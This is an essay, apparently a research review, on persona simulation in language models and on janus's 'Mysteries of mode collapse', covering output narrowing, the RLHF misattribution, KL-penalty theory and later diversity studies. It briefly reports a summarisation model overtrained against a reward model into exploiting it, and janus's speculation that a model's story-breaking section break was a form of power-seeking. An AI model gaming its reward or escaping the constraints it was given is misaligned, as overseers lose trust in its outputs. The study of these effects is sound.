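*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) includes a basic test of whether models express the personas they are given. The study collected 145,090 posts and comments from simulated users and trained a classifier to identify which of 43 personas had written each one. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, 14 times the rate expected by chance, and 50.8% of the time on texts by a single model, Gemma. The personas clearly affected the text, but the classifier may have relied partly on subject matter, which even a superficial imitation would get right.

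Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, set a harder test. They gave models a forced choice between answers A and B and changed one attribute of the persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk. The effect of an attribute is the resulting change in the log odds of A:

d = z(question, persona with value 1) − z(question, persona with value 2),

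where z = log p(A) − log p(B). They measured this for 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version with some post-training. All the models were fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They then asked how post-training changes these effects. The simplest account is that it multiplies them all by the same number. The alternative gives each attribute its own multiplier for each kind of question. They fitted both accounts to 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. In OLMo-3, the separate multipliers reduced the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. Under the strictest test, the improvement was statistically significant in only one other pair. Post-training strengthened most persona effects in OLMo-3 but weakened the effect of gender, so it doesn't simply scale every effect by the same amount.

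Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects can be predictable in one setting without carrying over to another. After one adjustment for overall strength, multipliers taken from another model still predicted worse than a single shared multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers between models. When the prompts were reworded, multipliers refitted to the new wording did better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the prompt's examples or the country it mentioned often did little harm.

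The simulator idea is compatible with the poor transfer between models, since two networks could easily learn different mixtures of characters. The losses from rewording are harder to reconcile with it. If a description picks out a stable character, that character shouldn't change much when someone rewords the description or the question. A defender could reply that wording is itself evidence about who is speaking, but the more that small changes in wording count as evidence, the less useful it is to talk about one persona.

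In a separate comparison with human surveys, post-trained models always responded more strongly to personas than their base models did, but their answers could fit those of real people less well. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this loss of fit, but it didn't correct cases where the model ranked groups of people in the wrong order.

### Where later papers place the credit

By 2026 a researcher could cite *Simulators*, the role-play paper in *Nature* or Marks and colleagues for the simulator idea. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites janus among others when it introduces the hypothesis that models learn to simulate the personas in their training text. It argues that inferring a speaker's persona makes their text easier to predict, and raises the concern that the assistant's values may be a patchwork of other people's. The paper uses the citation to frame its work, and it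 describes the essay fairly because it presents the idea as a hypothesis.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) cites Shanahan and colleagues, along with another paper, for the factual claim that training text enables models to express many personas. As with Keeling and Street, this treats a paper that offered a way of talking as evidence. The study aims to make an unwanted persona hard to bring out, even when the model is prompted for it. It notes that a persona may be absent under the normal assistant prompt and still appear on request, so checking the assistant's default behaviour isn't enough.

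*R²A* (2026) cites Marks and colleagues when it introduces its version of the mixture formula, in which the sources are persona states. It adds that the formula describes behaviour and doesn't require the network to have separate parts. Janus's defenders had given Habryka the same answer.

| Paper | Words used | Work credited there | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | "a simulated character with consistent traits" | None | No citation |
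| Marks and colleagues | "We claim no originality" | janus and five others | Framing |
| Marks and colleagues | "an agent model or persona" | Andreas, janus | Framing |
| *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* | "the simulator picture of language models" | janus, Shanahan and colleagues, Andreas | Framing |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | "It has thus been hypothesized" | janus, Marks and colleagues, Chalmers | Framing |
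| *LLM Persona Unlearning* | "enabling them to express a range of personas" | Shanahan and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues | Evidence |
| *R²A* | "explains language-model behavior" | Marks and colleagues | Framing |

None of these works cites the essays in order to test them. The most direct attempt to test simulator theory by name was a forum post, *I was wrong simulator theory is real*. It describes showing a model a series of incorrect answers to see whether it would continue as someone who gets things wrong. The post reports that the model at first did not, which looked like strong evidence against the theory until a bug turned up in the data. With the bug fixed, the model did continue the pattern of wrong answers. This result fits simulator theory but, as the post acknowledges, it also fits several other explanations. A model that had only learned to continue patterns, with no representation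 of a speaker, could give the same result.

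## What "Mysteries of mode collapse" observed and what it got wrong

If a base model is a simulator in janus's sense, running it twice on the same opening should usually give two different stories. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus described an instruction-tuned model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, that often gave nearly the same text each time. janus moved the planned sections on hypotheses and proposed experiments to another draft, so the essay is almost entirely observations, some of which are much better evidence than others.

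### What the term means

janus defines mode collapse as "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns". The name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older way of training image generators. One network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. If the generator finds a few images that the second network can't catch, it may go on producing only those, so a GAN trained on handwritten digits might draw nothing but ones and sevens. Each kind of digit is a mode, or peak, in the training data, and the generator has lost most of them.

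A language model is not trained to fool a second network, so janus borrowed the term to describe the symptom, not the cause. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, also uses the term for a loss of diversity after RLHF or instruction tuning. Its examples include models that refuse to write poems without rhyme.

Mode collapse is different from *model collapse*, which occurs when developers train a series of models, each on text generated by earlier ones. Each model learns from a limited sample, so rare kinds of text gradually disappear. OpenAI did train text-davinci-002 partly on model outputs, but janus was describing how narrow one model's answers were, whatever the source of its training data.

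A low temperature also makes a model repeat itself, but users can raise the temperature again. The repetition janus saw occurred at a temperature of 1, where the program samples from the model's unmodified probabilities.

### Bugs, random numbers and a lawyer who leaves

janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" and got a set of very similar replies, all to the effect that the question has no one answer. The model frequently gave its tokens probabilities above 99%. A passage of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, will come out the same word for word 82% of the time. At 50% per token, that would happen about once in a million draws. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same reply with the subject changed.

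When readers tried the bare question, the model began with "Yes" 38% of the time, with "There" (usually leading to "There is no simple answer") 36% of the time, and with "Bugs are real" 12% of the time. One of these readers had guessed from the essay that the evasive answer came up about 90% of the time. When another reader asked the model to answer clearly and concisely, it gave a straight answer more than 95% of the time. The essay's screenshots therefore support the claim that the model was nearly certain of its wording once it had started an answer, but not that it always evaded the question.

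The random numbers are better evidence, because it's clear what an unbiased model would do. janus asked the models for a random integer between 0 and 100 and began the reply with "Ok, the integer is", so each of the 101 numbers should have a probability of about 1%. The base model davinci came fairly close, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Across other prompts, text-davinci-002's top choice had a probability of roughly 10% to 70% and was usually 97, 33 or 42. Small changes in wording rarely changed the top choice, but an entirely different prompt often did.

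People are also bad at making up random numbers, so a model that imitates a person ought to be somewhat biased. janus avoided this problem with prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. On these prompts, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. However, when it imitated a Python interpreter running a random-number command, its probabilities were fairly even, and more even than davinci's. The model could evidently represent an even spread, at least in a context that looked like code.

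A story prompt worried janus more. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and had asked for a lawyer. janus asked text-davinci-002 to tell the story from the lawyer's point of view, in the clipped style of posts on the message board 4chan. In nearly every version the lawyer left just as the story was getting started. Starting from a later point in the story changed little except whether the Google employee was "disappointed", "relieved" or "crestfallen".

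OpenAI probably didn't train the model on many such stories, so janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to kinds of text outside the post-training data. That hypothesis depends on the base model telling the story differently. When a researcher at Conjecture later ran a similar prompt on davinci, the lawyer left in six of ten versions, three got stuck repeating themselves, and one did neither. This shows that leaving was a fairly obvious way for the story to go. But the test used a temperature of only 0.3, which turns odds of two to one into about ten to one, so davinci may have been less narrow at a temperature of 1.

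### Why a higher temperature didn't help

Several people suggested to janus that post-training had only lowered the model's effective temperature. janus tested this by raising the sampling temperature. At 1.4, the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9, the text soon became incoherent, but it still followed the usual template until the model sampled a nonsensical token.

Suppose, for example, that one token has a probability of 99%, nine sensible alternatives share 0.9%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.1%.

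| Tokens | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.4 | Temperature 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top token | 99% | 86% | 30% |
| Nine sensible alternatives, together | 0.9% | 6% | 7% |
| 10,000 nonsensical tokens, together | 0.1% | 9% | 63% |

Raising the temperature moves probability away from the top token, but most of it goes to nonsensical tokens because they far outnumber the sensible ones.

The word salad counts against the simple temperature explanation. If post-training had only made the model behave like its base model at a temperature of 0.25, a setting of 1.9 would be equivalent to running the base model at about 0.48, which should give coherent but rather repetitive text. Temperature also never changes the ranking of tokens by probability, yet text-davinci-002's ranking of the random numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. janus correctly suspected that OpenAI had built text-davinci-002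 on a different base model, code-davinci-002, but that model's number preferences were typically very similar to davinci's.

janus considered removing the most likely tokens and rescaling the rest. This fails too, because some tokens *should* be nearly certain, such as the second half of a word. Whoever repairs the probabilities would have to know which of the model's confident predictions are justified.

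### Returning to the same ending

As evidence for the claim about attractors, janus took one answer to a variation of the bugs question, changed part of it, and had the model continue from the change. One edit said that some people believe bugs are real because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model worked this into its answer, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, which said that it is up to the individual to decide whether they believe bugs are real. janus tried several edits before finding one that produced a different ending, and even then the model assigned high probability to each token.

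The essay includes the edited texts, so it properly documents what the model did. But all the edits were to one answer, at temperature 0. janus also reports finding no such attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures, but gives no logs of the search. That comparison matters because a base model at temperature 0 is also very repetitive.

janus thought that this behaviour resembled a goal-directed agent more than a simulator, while adding that the significance was unclear. A commenter objected that the final sentence about bugs would fit after almost any middle. Returning to it therefore required no planning, and the example would be stronger if the model had changed its intermediate steps to justify a fixed conclusion. I think the commenter is right. An ending that suits every version of an essay is also what one would expect from a model that has learned a template.

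janus does say that many prompts caused no collapse. Questions and instructions were the most likely to cause it, as were prompts that the model could answer by repeating an earlier passage. Riley Goodside, who was known for experimenting with prompts, had posted the model's absurd descriptions of letters, in which every letter seemed to consist of rectangles and lines. janus got much better descriptions by starting the prompt with examples that each described a letter in a different way. At least some of the missing variety was still available to a user who knew how to ask for it.

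### The summaries and the wedding parties

Two other cases in the essay come from different models, which had gone through reinforcement learning against a learned reward.

The better documented of these is in an appendix to OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. The researchers deliberately overtrained a model against a reward model that predicted human ratings. Its summaries all followed one strange template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and an invented word, "thoghtwise". This is published evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an extreme form of mode collapse, and a paper making that claim could cite OpenAI directly. It doesn't show how much mode collapse happens when developers stop before overtraining.

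The more famous case is an anecdote that Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus. A team there once accidentally over-trained a model to produce text with positive sentiment, and its stories would end up at a wedding party no matter how they opened. The plot usually led there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

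The story comes without prompts, counts or outputs, and janus introduces it as "something like this". Christiano says the team tried only openings from a collection of fiction. The story is credible, partly because Christiano was there and partly because the summaries show a similar failure. But it can't support a claim about how often RLHF causes such attractors or about ordinary assistants. The reward was also unusually narrow. A program that scores text for cheerfulness can rate a wedding highest after any opening, while raters who judge whether a reply answers the question will prefer different replies to different questions.

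janus offered two ideas about the wedding parties. One was that the section break might be a form of power-seeking, because it freed the model from the constraints of the earlier text. janus predicted that more training would make such breaks more common, but as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into it. The other was that RLHF first creates many separate attractors, as in text-davinci-002, which then merge into a single one as training continues. That idea depended on text-davinci-002 being an RLHF model.

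### How the correction came about

In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that its InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, the service through which customers use its models. It called RLHF the "core technique" for training them. In a footnote, it said that the API versions used a "similar but slightly different" training method, which it would describe in a later publication.

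Many people took this to mean that text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model on the API, had been trained with RLHF. janus discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months and attributed it to RLHF, and nobody objected. The essay then appeared on 8 November with RLHF in its title.

By 19 November several credible sources had told janus that this was wrong. janus corrected the essay and posted a separate notice of the error. janus had only just come across OpenAI's footnote and could only call the real training a "mystery method". OpenAI's index of its models for researchers lists text-davinci-002 under supervised fine-tuning on top-rated answers, a method OpenAI called FeedME. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) later summarised the index in an appendix. A newer model, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF.

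In the correction, janus said they couldn't remember when they had started treating the assumption as fact, and thought that silence from people who should have known better had seemed like confirmation. janus apologised for helping to spread a "misinformation cascade". RLHF had also been an attractive explanation because text-davinci-002 seemed far too confident for a model trained only to predict text, which should be no more confident than the data justify.

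That last argument is weaker than it looks, because supervised fine-tuning rewards accurate prediction of the *fine-tuning* examples. If the top-rated answers to peculiar questions nearly all began with "There is no one answer", a probability of 99% for those words would be well calibrated for that data, even if it would be poorly calibrated for internet text as a whole. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how those answers began, because the company didn't publish the examples.

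In the correction, janus asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the unrevised text says text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF, and wrote that the error affected little besides the title. The error doesn't affect the logs, which record what the model did however it was trained. But it does affect the suggestion that attractors merge as RLHF continues, which treats text-davinci-002 and the wedding-party model as two stages of the same process. In an edit to the original comment, the moderator who had chosen the essay to be featured on LessWrong guessed that the essay wouldn't have been featured if the mistake had come to light earlier.

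RLHF could still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's January announcement, later said that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF and were already repetitive, text-davinci-002 might have become repetitive by training on their outputs. This is speculation, since Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models.

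In a later forum thread, *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, posters argued over how much OpenAI was to blame. The first poster called the announcement a fairly definitive case of lying. Someone replied that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied, but that the documentation was easy to misread and the company did little to correct the impression. The milder reading seems fairer, given the footnote. Still, few readers would have guessed that "similar but slightly different" meant a method with no reinforcement learning in it, which partly excuses janus's original mistake.

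### The test on an RLHF model

The release of text-davinci-003 made a direct comparison possible, and in March 2023 a researcher at Conjecture published one, titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. "Differentially" here means "more than supervised fine-tuning does".

The post measures mode collapse by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few:

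H = −Σ p log₂ p.

If all 101 numbers from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the entropy is 6.66 bits. If one number has a probability of 70% and the others are equally likely, the entropy falls to 2.87 bits. If the top number has a probability of only 10%, the entropy is still 6.45 bits, so the weaker preferences that janus reported would barely lower the entropy.

On janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003 didn't have text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97. On a new prompt that asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. The author conceded that this result was weaker than hoped, because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to be answering that prompt with a number. Across four prompts, two from the essay and two new, the base model's entropy wasn't consistently higher than the other models'.

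The two new prompts imitated a Python session and a command line. janus had already reported that text-davinci-002 spread its numbers fairly evenly when imitating Python, so there was little reason to expect much collapse on half the prompts in this small comparison. The author chose the new prompts partly because they didn't resemble the questions and instructions used in post-training, and noted that early attempts to turn them into questions hadn't produced mode collapse either. The entropies were also uncertain because OpenAI's service gave probabilities for only some of the tokens.

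The post is good evidence that janus's best-known example doesn't carry over to an RLHF model, but much weaker evidence that RLHF preserves diversity, which the author didn't claim. An addition to the post mentions that in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released just after the tests, an RLHF model's answers have lower entropy and are less well calibrated than its base model's.

In the comments, a reader with long experience of generating poetry objected that the measure didn't capture the loss of variety. The reader found davinci the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003, whose poems almost all sounded like greeting cards. The reader pointed out that a model can have many possible next words at every step and still end every story at a wedding. The author agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure, and had tried comparing whole answers with an embedding model,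 but gave up because it often placed similar answers far apart. Later papers on output diversity use various other measures.

### Why RLHF can still narrow a model's outputs

The follow-up predicted that RLHF would preserve variety because it usually penalizes moving away from the base model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often doesn't. Whether the penalty preserves variety depends on its strength.

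The mathematics was available six months before janus's essay. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) first considers training with no KL penalty. The highest average reward then comes from a model that always gives the best-scoring response, or chooses only among those that tie for best. The paper calls this *distribution collapse*. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the reward doesn't measure variety.

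With the penalty, training has a different optimum. If π₀ is again the original model, r the reward and β the weight on the penalty, the best possible model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, one can rewrite the average reward minus the penalty as

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part doesn't depend on π, the model being trained. The second part is smallest when π and π* are identical, since KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive for all others. So training with this penalty is the same as pulling the model towards π*.

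Suppose the original model gives four answers a probability of 25% each, and one answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the rewarded answer's weight by e, about 2.72, which raises its probability to 2.72 / (2.72 + 3), or 48%. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, about 148, and the probability rises to 98%.

| β | Share of the rewarded answer | Share of each other answer |
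|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 24% |
| 1 | 48% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.7% |

The same calculation shows why it was reasonable to suspect that RLHF had skewed the random numbers. If 101 numbers start out equally likely, the number 97 scores 0.1 higher than the rest, and β is 0.02, the probability of 97 rises to about 60%, which is within the range janus observed. But text-davinci-002 reached that range with a different training method, so the method can't be inferred from a strong preference for one number.

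Korbak and colleagues think RLHF preserves the original model's fluency and diversity because of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that was possible before training keeps some probability. This is correct in the strict sense of "possible", but at a β of 0.2, someone who asks the question 50 times will on average see one of the other three answers only once, and most users would call that a collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful description. Maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only opposes that pressure, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

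Giving all good answers the same reward doesn't restore variety. If the original model gives one good answer a probability of 9% and another 1%, equal rewards leave the first nine times as likely as the second for any β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that with a weak penalty or equal rewards, the optimum tends to concentrate on a single group of good answers. A better training algorithm wouldn't help, since it would reach the same optimum more reliably. They propose rescaling the rewards instead, and report that this improved diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

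Real networks also can't reach every distribution. For tasks where an answer is simply valid or invalid, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β will then favour narrow models. Suppose half of the original model's answers are valid, spread equally over 100 possibilities. Ideally, training would keep all 100 and remove the errors. If the network can't do that, the best available options may be a varied model that keeps all 100 with an error rate of 5% and a repetitive one that always gives the same valid answer. The varied model has an average reward of 0.95 and a divergence of 0.49 from the original, while the repetitive one has a reward of 1 and a divergence of 5.3. Training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence, which favours the varied model when β is above about 0.01 and the repetitive one when β is lower.

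## How papers on output diversity cite the mode collapse essay

janus had corrected *Mysteries of mode collapse* eleven months before Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues cited it in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They cite it twice. The introduction credits janus with "some speculation" about how the steps of RLHF training might affect diversity, then turns to two earlier papers for work that has "shown a decrease". That is a framing citation, and the sentence itself separates the speculation from the evidence. The second citation comes after the experiments, where Kirk and colleagues offer one of their results as evidence of the mode collapse "hypothesised to occur under RLHF fine-tuning". This is a test citation, because they had measured the thing themselves.

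Neither sentence repeats the mistake about text-davinci-002, and the reference list gives the essay's new title, which leaves out RLHF. But the paper doesn't mention the correction, which janus had also posted separately as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, so a reader could easily assume that the hypothesis came from observing an RLHF model. The omission matters because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, which is the baseline in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. They measured how much further RLHF narrows the output of a model that has already had the same kind of training as the model in most of janus's logs.

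### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, then used it for reinforcement learning with the penalty weight β set to 0.05. They also tested best-of-16, a method without reinforcement learning in which the fine-tuned model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks the best. If best-of-16 outputs were as narrow as RLHF outputs, the reward model would be the likely cause.

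To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1 and calculated two averages from some diversity score D:

per-input diversity = (1/500) Σᵢ D(the 16 summaries of post i)

across-input diversity = D(one summary from each of the 500 posts)

A model that nearly always picks 97 when asked for a random number has low per-input diversity. In Christiano's anecdote, the model's stories ended at a wedding whatever the opening, so that model would have low across-input diversity.

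They used three versions of D. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens, with a correction for length. The second uses Sentence-BERT, a network that turns each summary into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and subtracts the average similarity from 1. The third uses a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and gives a higher score for more contradictions.

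RLHF summaries of the same post were much less varied than those from supervised fine-tuning, both in wording and in meaning. Across different posts, summaries from supervised fine-tuning were generally slightly more varied. Best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied across posts as those from supervised fine-tuning, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop in variety. The contradiction classifier found no meaningful difference between any of the models. The same pattern appeared in another family of models, OPT, at several sizes.

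Kirk and colleagues use the term "mode collapse" for the across-input result, which they call the first rigorous demonstration of such collapse from RLHF specifically. This is a slightly odd match for the essay, because most of janus's logs show many samples from a single prompt. Kirk and colleagues found the larger gap in that single-prompt setting, but they don't cite janus for it.

Kirk and colleagues also found that a heavier KL penalty lowered both per-input diversity and performance. The reward formula implies that a heavier penalty should preserve more variety by keeping the model closer to its fine-tuned starting point. The formula describes the best possible model, which training may not reach, but Kirk and colleagues give no theoretical explanation and leave the question to later research.

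They also found no meaningful difference in diversity between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF when the task was following instructions. They suspect this is because their measures suit short texts better than long answers. The training data may also explain it. The fine-tuned model in that test, from the AlpacaFarm project, was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. If those answers had already made its outputs less varied, RLHF would have had less variety left to remove. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes the same effect in models that never had RLHF, whose outputs became as uniform as ChatGPT's because their developers trained them on ChatGPT's outputs.

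### The same claim without the essay

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) made the general claim about RLHF without citing janus. Their paper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came out three months before Kirk and colleagues' and has a paragraph headed "RL contributes to mode collapse". The paragraph cites four papers, the earliest from 2021, that report less diverse samples after reinforcement learning. It also cites a finding that RLHF models expressed a narrow range of political views.

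janus isn't in their reference list. They had no general objection to forum posts, since they cite one by Christiano from the Alignment Forum. At least one of them, Tomasz Korbak, probably knew the essay, because janus thanks Korbak in it for useful discussions. They may simply have preferred papers with measurements. In any case, the claim that reinforcement learning reduces diversity had published support before janus wrote about it, so it never depended on the essay.

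Casper and colleagues also point out that narrowing can be desirable. If an assistant assigns a 90% probability to "yes" as the answer to a question, they would rather it answered "probably" every time than "yes" 90% of the time and "no" the other 10%.

O'Mahony and colleagues begin *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) by calling it "a well-known anecdotal observation" that instruction-tuned models have less varied outputs. A longer version of the abstract gives the example of ChatGPT, which seemed unable to tell more than a handful of jokes. Abstracts rarely include citations, so this wording doesn't show whether the body of the paper credits janus.

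They measured the diversity of a model's next-token predictions separately from the diversity of its finished outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. The forum test of text-davinci-003 had measured only the diversity of next-token predictions.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* used 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. Successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different authors, which the paper attributes to overfitting during alignment. But versions of a commercial model can differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one stage of training. Mohammadi's *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) also uses the word "attractors". This is only weak evidence of borrowing, because janus took the word from the study of dynamical systems and Mohammadi could have done the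 same.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) comes closest to repeating janus's random-number test. West and Potts compared base models with their aligned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including random numbers, rock-paper-scissors, hide-and-seek and creative writing. The base models consistently did better. Aligned models preferred the number 7, and in some game states they were almost completely predictable. Predictability is a handicap in rock-paper-scissors because a player who plays rock 90% of the time loses 90% of the time to an opponent who always plays paper, whereas a player who chooses at random loses a third of the time against any opponent.

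West and Potts also found that models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks. Their comparison gives better evidence that post-training skews random numbers than janus's logs of one discontinued model do, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

### Which stage narrows the outputs

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) list earlier studies that attribute the collapse to different stages of training. These are the reward step in creative tasks, supervised fine-tuning in reasoning, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) in storytelling. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

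The reasoning result comes from Dang and colleagues' *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), which measures *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. During supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose while pass@k quickly fell, and later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. For example, suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model scores higher on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts the first solves nearly every problem while the second still solves 60%.

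Karouzos and colleagues traced losses in diversity through Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. Two lines, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, but on different data. A third, RL-Zero, goes from the base model directly to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity, measured with Sentence-BERT, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

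| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity the most in both of the longer lines. Karouzos and colleagues connect the size of the loss to the training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two other models, while the data for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. The developers also started Instruct from the version of Think that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Its figure of −38 therefore means that a second round of fine-tuning, on broader data, restored some of the diversity lost in the first. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce diversity by the same amount, although retraining a collapsed model might have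 had some effect whatever the data.

DPO reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because most of Think's loss had already happened. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity, so the data seems to have affected the timing of the loss more than its final size.

Lower accuracy keeps RL-Zero from being an easy solution. On a set of school mathematics problems, its versions were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

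These results don't settle the dispute about RLHF in janus's original title. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right, and had no KL penalty. The stage closest to RLHF is DPO, which also trains on preferences, though a GPT model supplied some of the judgements for Instruct. The study also covers only one family of fairly small models, and the two main lines differ in more than one respect. Karouzos and colleagues accordingly write in places that the loss of diversity "co-varies" with the data, but in their abstract they make the stronger claim that data composition determines it.

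Still, the 2026 study's finding fits what janus saw in text-davinci-002 surprisingly well. That model was a product of supervised fine-tuning, and the study helps explain why its outputs narrowed so much.

### Disagreements between measures

One measure of diversity can rise while another falls. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests of story writing, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Shypula and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), report nearly the reverse, that preference tuning reduces variety in syntax but preserves variety in meaning. Kirk and colleagues had found that RLHF reduced both.

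Part of the disagreement is over whether bad answers should count toward diversity. Suppose a base model writes 16 programs, and four work, each with a different approach. A tuned model also writes 16, and 12 work, but they use only six different approaches. The tuned model repeats itself more but gives the user six working approaches instead of four. Shypula and colleagues measured diversity in this quality-adjusted way, and tuned models scored higher than base models because they produced more good outputs.

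Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the drop in diversity after post-training came from models making fewer mistakes, by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with about 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. So post-training reduces diversity mostly by removing mistakes on some tasks, but it also makes correct answers more repetitive on others.

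They also used the *Vendi score*, which estimates the effective number of different answers in a set. If 16 answers consist of two unrelated texts, each repeated eight times, the score is 2. If 15 are identical and one is unrelated, the score is 1.26. The average across tasks fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished ones. For stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a language model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who reads one story is better off with a finished model, and would notice how similar its stories are only after reading many.

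A low score may also reflect the prompt more than the model. Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they said that models' answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues plotted those answers, ran clustering methods on them and had a language model label what each one compared time to. None of these analyses supported the claim of two clusters.

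Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if their writers have nothing in common. With a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues found that some excess similarity remained, but that much of what the earlier paper called homogeneity comes from answering the same question. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. The objection is less serious for comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version on the same prompts, because the shared topic then affects both scores.

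Standard diversity measures can also miss sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Repeated emotional arcs are much closer to the wedding parties in janus's essay than repeated words are, so a good score based on counting distinct words doesn't rule out the kind of collapse that interested janus most.

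### What restores variety

janus found that a higher temperature produced nonsense before it produced variety, and Karouzos and colleagues now cite a 2025 paper by Verine and colleagues for the conclusion that temperature can't recover what training has removed. They also tested whether a reasoning model gets its variety back when it answers without reasoning first. It became less accurate on most tasks and hardly more varied on any.

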